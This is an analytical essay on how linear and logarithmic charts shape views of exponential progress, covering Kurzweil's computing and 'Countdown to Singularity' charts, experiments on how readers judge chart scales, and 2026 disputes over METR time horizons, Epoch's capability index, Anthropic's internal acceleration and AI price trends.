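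Linear charts do exaggerate in the sense that they can also make steady exponential growth look as if it started suddenly. For example, one quantity might double every two years for 40 years, while another stays at 1% of the same final value for almost 27 years and then doubles every two years. On a linear chart ten centimetres tall, the two lines are never more than a millimetre apart. On a logarithmic chart, the first line is straight, while the second is flat for two-thirds of its length and then bends upward. Only the second quantity has a real turning point, but a reader of the linear chart would see one in both.

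Logarithmic charts have the opposite fault, because they make recent gains look small. On a chart that covers 20 powers of ten in 20 centimetres, the latest doubling is only three millimetres high, although it adds as much computing as all the earlier doublings combined. People planning for electricity, factories or storage need the absolute amounts, which are easier to read on a linear chart.

One way to check a dramatic linear chart is to redraw it with the data ending ten years earlier and the top of the axis set to that year's value. If the older chart has the same knee at the same distance from its right edge, the apparent take-off in the newer chart is not evidence that the last decade was unusual.

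### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart also seems to show progress accelerating towards the present, but for a different reason. It plots major events in the history of life and technology, with how long ago each event happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next event on the vertical axis. In the best-known version, both axes are logarithmic, and the points form a nearly straight line that descends towards the present as the gaps between events get shorter.

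Kevin Drum, a journalist who largely accepted Kurzweil's hardware forecasts, noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before its publication. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, he called this cheating and extended the line to the previous month. On the extended line, world-changing inventions should have been arriving about a week apart. Kelly reprinted Drum's chart as evidence that the singularity always seems to be now.

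Kurzweil told Drum by email, "It isn't valid to extend a log-log plot." He wrote that a trend can be extended if time is on a linear axis and the technology will not run into limits. A logarithmic axis that measures time before the present cannot extend into the future, and he had used it only to show that events had sped up in the past. He repeated the argument in his reply to Kelly and called Drum's extension "utterly invalid".

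His point about the future is correct, because the present would be at zero and a logarithmic axis has no zero. But Drum had only filled in the recent past, which such an axis can show. The problem with Drum's extension is how the events fit the axis.

The gap after an event can never be longer than the event's age, because the next event has also already happened. An event from last month, for example, can have a gap of at most a month. Every point must therefore be on or below a diagonal that falls towards the present, and how far below depends on which events the author includes.

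Modis supplied the data for at least one version of the chart. He collected 302 milestones from timelines by various scientists and other sources, then grouped them into 28, counting back from the year 2000. The table shows a selection, with gaps calculated from his dates.

| Milestone | Years ago | Years until the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life on Earth | 4.0 billion | 1.8 billion | 46% |
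| First multicellular life | 1.0 billion | 616 million | 59% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.7 million | 75% |
| Agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 43% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Printing and the Renaissance | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Modern physics, radio and the automobile | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Of the 27 gaps between Kurzweil's milestones, 26 are between 35% and 75% of the earlier event's age, and the median is 51%. Points spaced this way are bound to look like a straight line on logarithmic axes that cover almost ten powers of ten. The spacing also explains Drum's result. If a gap is about half the earlier event's age, an event from a month ago should have a gap of about two weeks, which is close to his figure of one week.

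The axis alone does not force this pattern, because if important events had occurred every hundred years throughout history, the gaps would form a horizontal line. But listing one event per century over billions of years would take tens of millions of entries. An author who wants a few dozen events to represent the whole period has to choose fewer per century the further back they go. If 28 events were spread evenly along a logarithmic axis from 15.4 billion years ago to five years ago, each gap would be about 55% of the age of the event before it, almost the same as the median in Modis's list.

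Modis raised this possibility himself in 2012. People remember recent events better than distant ones, and he suggested that the pattern might arise solely because events seem less important as time passes. An acquaintance had told him to add Facebook to his list because she considered it as important as the Internet. He wondered whether anyone would know what either was in a thousand years.

Modis's data had other problems. Two of his timelines depended heavily on the rest, because he had added the dates to one and guessed the other. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. According to Modis, Kurzweil then added the average of 13 of the timelines as another timeline and described the total as 15 independent sources.

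### An exponential or a hyperbola

In his essay, Kelly confuses this chart with the charts of computing. He writes that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a log-log graph, but it becomes straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, as in Kurzweil's price-performance charts. Equal steps along a logarithmic time axis might mark 1, 10 and 100 years. At those points, a quantity that doubles every year has risen by 0.3, 3 and 30 powers of ten, so its line curves steeply upward.

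A power law, y = k × tⁿ, is straight on log-log axes, because

log y = log k + n × log t.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, used this property to identify the curve behind the Countdown chart. He turned each gap into a rate, the number of milestones per year, and fitted a hyperbola to Modis's dates:

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t).

The rate of milestones would become infinite in 2029. In 1829 it was about one per century, and in the year 29 about one per thousand years. Korotayev objects to Kurzweil calling the pattern exponential, since an exponential never becomes infinite. He reports that a separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gives almost the same curve, with a singularity in 2027.

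Korotayev considers this a real regularity of evolution and reports that the formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation in Modis's list. But the formula is mostly the rule of half in another form. A rate of 2/(2029 − t) means that each gap is about half the time left until 2029, which for all but the latest events is nearly the same as half the event's age in 2000. Any list with such gaps will fit a hyperbola closely and produce a singularity near the date it was compiled. Panov's list is only limited confirmation because he presented it in 2003, looking back from almost the same moment as Modis.

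Looking at the record from another date would help separate real acceleration from selective memory. Kelly claims that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and seen a singularity in his own time. Franklin could not have done so with Modis's milestones, because the last two gaps completed by 1800 were about 900 and 316 years, which do not point to a singularity in 1800. Kelly would be right only if Franklin had added many recent events that later authors dropped.

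In 2012, Modis calculated that if change per milestone kept growing exponentially, new milestones would arrive in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and then every six days by 2022. He noted that the 2009 milestone was already overdue, and milestones came nowhere near the projected rate in 2022. Modis preferred an S-curve, which put the next milestone in 2033. Korotayev also expects the pace to slow after the date of his singularity.

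The chart is still compatible with real acceleration. Writing, printing and computers followed one another much faster than the early stages of animal evolution did. But the straightness of the line and its convergence on the present add little to that observation, and neither is evidence about the price of computing.

### How readers judge the two kinds of chart

Whether linear charts exaggerate progress also depends on what readers conclude from them. A reader who extends even the steep end of the curve in a straight line assumes constant absolute gains, and will expect too little if the doubling continues. The same chart can therefore make the present look like a turning point and still lead readers to underestimate later progress.

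Experiments have found underestimation of this kind since the 1970s. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition, from numbers or graphs. The estimates were far too low, and it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value.

The COVID-19 pandemic led several groups to compare linear and logarithmic scales directly. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed people a chart of deaths on one of the two scales. Those who saw the logarithmic chart understood the course of the pandemic less accurately and made worse predictions. The scale also changed how worried people were and which policies they preferred. William Ryan and Ellen Evers reported the same year that readers of logarithmic charts predicted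 growth less accurately and considered the disease less dangerous. *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024), a study of chart designs for values that cover many powers of ten, cites a similar warning about logarithmic scales in ecology.

These results are evidence against the claim that linear charts exaggerate. If the charts had made readers overestimate the danger, those readers should have made worse predictions than the other group, but they made better ones. The difference in worry is harder to interpret, because no one can say how worried a well-informed reader should have been.

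A chart's scale does not always affect attitudes. Sevi and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, surveyed 2,500 Canadians between 3 and 5 April 2020. They randomly assigned each person to see a linear chart of the country's cumulative cases, a logarithmic chart, or no information. The linear chart looked much more alarming, but support for confinement did not differ between the two chart groups. Participants were hearing about the outbreak every day, so their opinions may already have been too firm for one chart to change.

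Another experiment, reported in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, tested whether a logarithmic scale reduces people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. The scale helped them anticipate growth of around 31% per step, or a doubling about every 2.6 steps. Changing the range of the vertical axis made no difference to predictions from the logarithmic charts. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the problem of the knee, because changing that range moves the knee on a linear chart. The study recommends logarithmic charts for the early phase of an epidemic, when they show that a small outbreak is on the same path as a large one.

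The disagreement with Romano and colleagues may come from the data that people had to predict. If a series goes 100, 200, 400, extending the last segment with a ruler gives 600 on a linear chart and 800 on a logarithmic one. The logarithmic chart is right if the series keeps doubling, but the linear chart comes closer if growth slows and the next value is 550. A logarithmic chart therefore helps readers forecast only while growth is exponential, and they usually do not know whether it is.

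Some errors come from misreading the axis. The point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic axis is 316, but a reader used to linear axes may take it for 550. *Is my visualization better than yours?*, an experiment with Lithuanian participants and invented case numbers for three countries, added small unlabelled tick marks between the main labels for a similar reason. The problem is worse in charts of computing where one division stands for a factor of 100 or 1,000.

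These findings may not fully apply to Kurzweil's charts, because an epidemic can double in days and frighten people, while computing takes a year or more to double and most people welcome the result. The experiments also mainly measured predictions, understanding and attitudes, whereas critics of the knee claim that linear charts lead people to see a turning point where there is none. Researchers could test this claim directly by showing people the same exponential with several end dates and asking when growth took off. If their answers moved with the end date, as the geometry suggests they would, readers would be mistaking an effect of where the chart ends for a historical event.

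## Bends in charts of AI progress

Kurzweil plotted a century of machines, but the charts that people now use to judge AI progress start in 2019 or later, and their bends are based on a few dozen models. The most cited chart comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, and plots the length of the tasks they can complete. Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many test scores, and several groups track the price of AI output.

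The dispute over these charts intensified in November 2026, when METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the report was the most influential new evidence behind a wave of much more urgent warnings.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it should have a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours, since it usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person would. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers.

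METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve for the chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

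h₈₀ = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For example, a model with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 should complete 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only 71 minutes.

METR introduced the measure in 2025. Its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reports that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up since 2024.

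### Three doubling times from one record

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks and published three doubling times.

| Models included | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | not given | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | not given | 17-fold |

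The three falling figures are not independent evidence of a bend, because the newest models are in all three rows and have the most influence on the shortest period. A single error could make the doubling time appear to fall. Suppose the horizon doubled every six months for seven years, but METR overestimated the newest model's horizon by a factor of two. Calculated from only the first and last models of each period, the doubling time would be 5.6 months over seven years, 5.1 over the last three and 4.8 over the last two.

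The actual fall is too large for that explanation alone. In two years, the horizon would double 3.7 times at the 196-day pace and 8.2 times at the 89-day pace. A single wrong estimate would have to be more than 20 times too high to account for the difference. The three rows therefore give good reason to suspect a bend, but they cannot show whether the line has one corner or curves throughout.

A proper test would fit all the models together, on one set of tasks, and compare a straight line with one whose slope changes, using the same safeguards against chance bends as for the computing records. METR's data make this difficult. Only three of the models (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) date from before 2023, and METR measured them only with the older tasks. METR found that exponential growth fitted the data much better than linear or hyperbolic growth, but that comparison included only models released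 by March 2025.

The new tasks made the line steeper. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's old set and 131 days on the new one. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on the old set and 3.5 minutes on the new one, while GPT-5, from August 2025, went from 138 minutes to 214. The doubling time between the two models therefore fell from 6.2 months to 4.9, although neither model had changed. METR considers the new set better but believes it measures a slightly different trend.

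### The edge of the task set

In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty term had made every success curve a little too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, and so steepened the trend line. Removing the term cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress when horizons double every 89 days.

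The shortage of long tasks matters more. In January only 31 of the 228 tasks were meant to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. None was longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks, so few were left to show where it would fail. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or 11 months of progress at the 89-day pace, so Lee could not tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. METR's David Rein also stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

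METR showed how little the data constrained its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon. When it changed the results so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved. This happened because the fitted curve no longer had to stay shallow to accommodate a few failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public lowered the estimate to about 7 hours.

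Errors in the human times can also bend the right-hand end of the line upward. Most estimates made without a timed attempt are within a factor of four of the true length, and METR is likely to have overestimated the tasks that look longest. A rough correction reduces the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40% and hardly affects models before Opus 4.5. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a still stronger model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

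METR extended the range in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks of about one working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is longer than the 89 days METR found for the period since 2024. The task sets differ too much for this comparison to show a slowdown, but it doesn't support the idea that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

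The slope is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that is the same for every task doesn't change the slope, but a bias that grows with difficulty would. If stronger professionals were timed on the harder tasks, for instance, those tasks would seem shorter than they are and the line would be too flat.

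On a linear axis, METR's chart has a knee that moves depending on where the chart ends, as Kurzweil's does. Lee gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. On a linear chart that ends with Opus 4.6, o1 is at 6% of full height and growth seems to take off in 2025. On one that ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model with a one-hour horizon, o1 is at two-thirds of full height.

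### Why Epoch's index is straight on an ordinary axis

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and fits expected scores with a curve like METR's:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Each extra point on the index C multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark by the same factor. If the odds start even and double three times, the score rises from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. The index therefore works like a logarithm, and steady progress makes a straight line on an ordinary vertical axis. Plotting the index on a logarithmic axis would take the logarithm twice.

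Epoch AI looked for a change in slope by fitting two straight segments to the best scores over time. The fit put the change in April 2024, after which growth was about 90% faster, at around 15 points a year instead of 8. Reasoning models such as o1, which companies train to work through a problem before answering, arrived close to that date. They are a plausible cause of the change, though Epoch AI found its date by searching the data.

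The speed-up may not extend to all AI abilities. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can easily train models by trial and error. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little for a strong test.

A single increase in the growth rate has different consequences from repeated increases. If growth rose from 8 to 15 points a year in 2024 and stayed there, the index would gain 30 points every two years. If the rate rose by another 90% after two years, it would reach about 29 points a year in 2026. Epoch AI's later estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно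 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Both figures are close to 15, so the industry's best models show one increase in the rate in 2024 and no clear second one.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb for comparing the index with the time horizon. Among the models that METR tested, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 8 points a year, the horizon would double every 7.5 months, and at 15 points a year, it would double every 4 months. The two charts therefore show roughly the same change, though only one has a logarithmic axis.

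They agree only while the rule holds. If I is the index and h the horizon,

doublings of h per year = (doublings of h per point of I) × (points of I per year).

Suppose Epoch's index rises by a steady 15 points a year, but each doubling of METR's time horizon starts to require four points rather than five. The doubling time would fall from 4 months to 3.2, and METR's line would bend upward while Epoch's stayed straight. Neither chart would contain an error. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has units like degrees Celsius, where each additional unit always represents the same increase. If he is right, nobody can test the claim that "AI is accelerating" until someone specifies a measure.

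### The steeper line at Anthropic

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes models it has not released. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company examining the AECI and other internal data. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, quotes their main estimate that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was a factor of about 2, possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

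Anthropic's faster growth in the public record is consistent with the industry's steady 14 to 16 points a year. Naam attributes much of it to catching up. If a company starts 10 points behind a frontier that rises 15 points a year, and the company gains 25 a year, it catches up after one year. Until then, its line is steeper than the frontier's, and the frontier's slope stays the same. After that, either the company slows down or the frontier's line bends too. Unreleased models may already be ahead of the public frontier, in which case a bend would appear in Anthropic's data first.

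Readers also disagree about whether the line became steeper or jumped once. Suppose the index normally gains 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds 10 more. Growth that year looks 1.7 times as fast, but the next year it returns to 15 points. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos. He argues that a single jump can't explain the company's internal models, which continue along a steeper line.

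dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with several trend lines and reached a middle position. With a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. If the change of slope comes ten weeks after the jump, to allow researchers time to use the new model, the ratio is 1.69. dprkay also warns that the error bars are large enough for the pattern to be noise. The choice of line therefore changes the estimate from 1.9 to about 1.6, which is still inside METR's range.

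METR thinks AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, with wide uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot settle the question because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's other reservations, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If growth was slow in those years, a return to normal would look like acceleration.

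In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd finds that AI companies' total revenue looks nearly straight on a logarithmic chart but bends upward, growing 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026. He attributes the bend to a mixture of growth rates. OpenAI grows 3- or 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total speeds up as Anthropic's share rises. This cannot fully explain the 2026 figure. At those rates, the total would grow 8-fold only if Anthropic already had at least two-thirds of the revenue, but Todd describes even a majority as still to come, so at least one of the companies must have grown faster than its trend.

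### The price of AI output

Kurzweil measured how much computing a dollar buys. In a closely related measure, researchers fix a level of AI performance, such as GPT-4's score on a science test, and track the price of output from the cheapest model that reaches it.

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Epoch AI, 2025) found that prices fell by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The median was 50-fold, or 200-fold when using only data from January 2024 onward. Part of this apparent sharp acceleration comes from the choice of milestones. When a model first reaches a difficult score, buyers have only an expensive flagship available, and the price can drop very quickly once rivals catch up. For recently reached milestones, the data cover only that early part of the decline.

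Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (November 2025), found slower declines of 5- to 10-fold a year. They tracked the cost of running a whole benchmark, which depends on both the price per token, the unit of text that companies charge for, and the number of tokens a model uses. If the price per token falls tenfold but a reasoning model uses five times as many tokens, an answer costs half as much. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed a gain of about threefold a year to better algorithms. The price of AI output can therefore fall far faster than chips improve, even if the line for chips stays straight.

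Such comparisons are unreliable over short periods. In Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (August 2026), one comparison gives opposite results over 7 months and over 13. This can easily happen with list prices, because companies cut them in steps. If one model's price halved in a single cut ten months ago while another's fell by 3% a month, the second fell more over the last 7 months (19% against 0%), but the first fell more over the last 13 (50% against 33%).

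### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

Naam mainly objects to what the charts measure. OpenAI and Google have published how often AI agents succeed at research tasks inside the companies. He estimates that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

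A constant gap of that size would lower the line without flattening it. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows why the choice of success rate matters. From March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the middle of those two ranges gives a 50% horizon that grows from about 51 minutes to 133, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grows only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The agents improved much more on long tasks than they did in reliability on short ones, so the same data produce a steep line at 50% and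 an almost flat one at 80%. The calculation is rough because it extends the curve far below two hours, and OpenAI's researchers may have given the agents different work as the models improved. But it supports what Naam says about reliability more than what he says about progress in general.

Other critics reject the vertical axis. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, argued in 2025 that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. METR agrees that human time is a very imperfect measure of difficulty for models. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks are contrived and that the people who timed them were a small, biased sample. These objections weaken any claim that a one-week horizon means an AI can do a week of someone's job. They do less to explain why the horizon has grown so fast, unless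 the models improved mainly at the kind of task METR can score. Some evidence suggests they did. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged in November that none of the new evaluations AI models had designed for them were useful.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects the bend to continue because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote after METR's report that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". His case depends on the feedback from AI to AI research as well as on the shape of the horizon chart. METR's 80% estimate is the most direct support for that feedback.

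The chart could hardly confirm such a forecast in advance. In one path of the forecast published with *AI 2027*, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Yet after one year it would be only about a third longer than under steady doubling, while METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covered a factor of 13.
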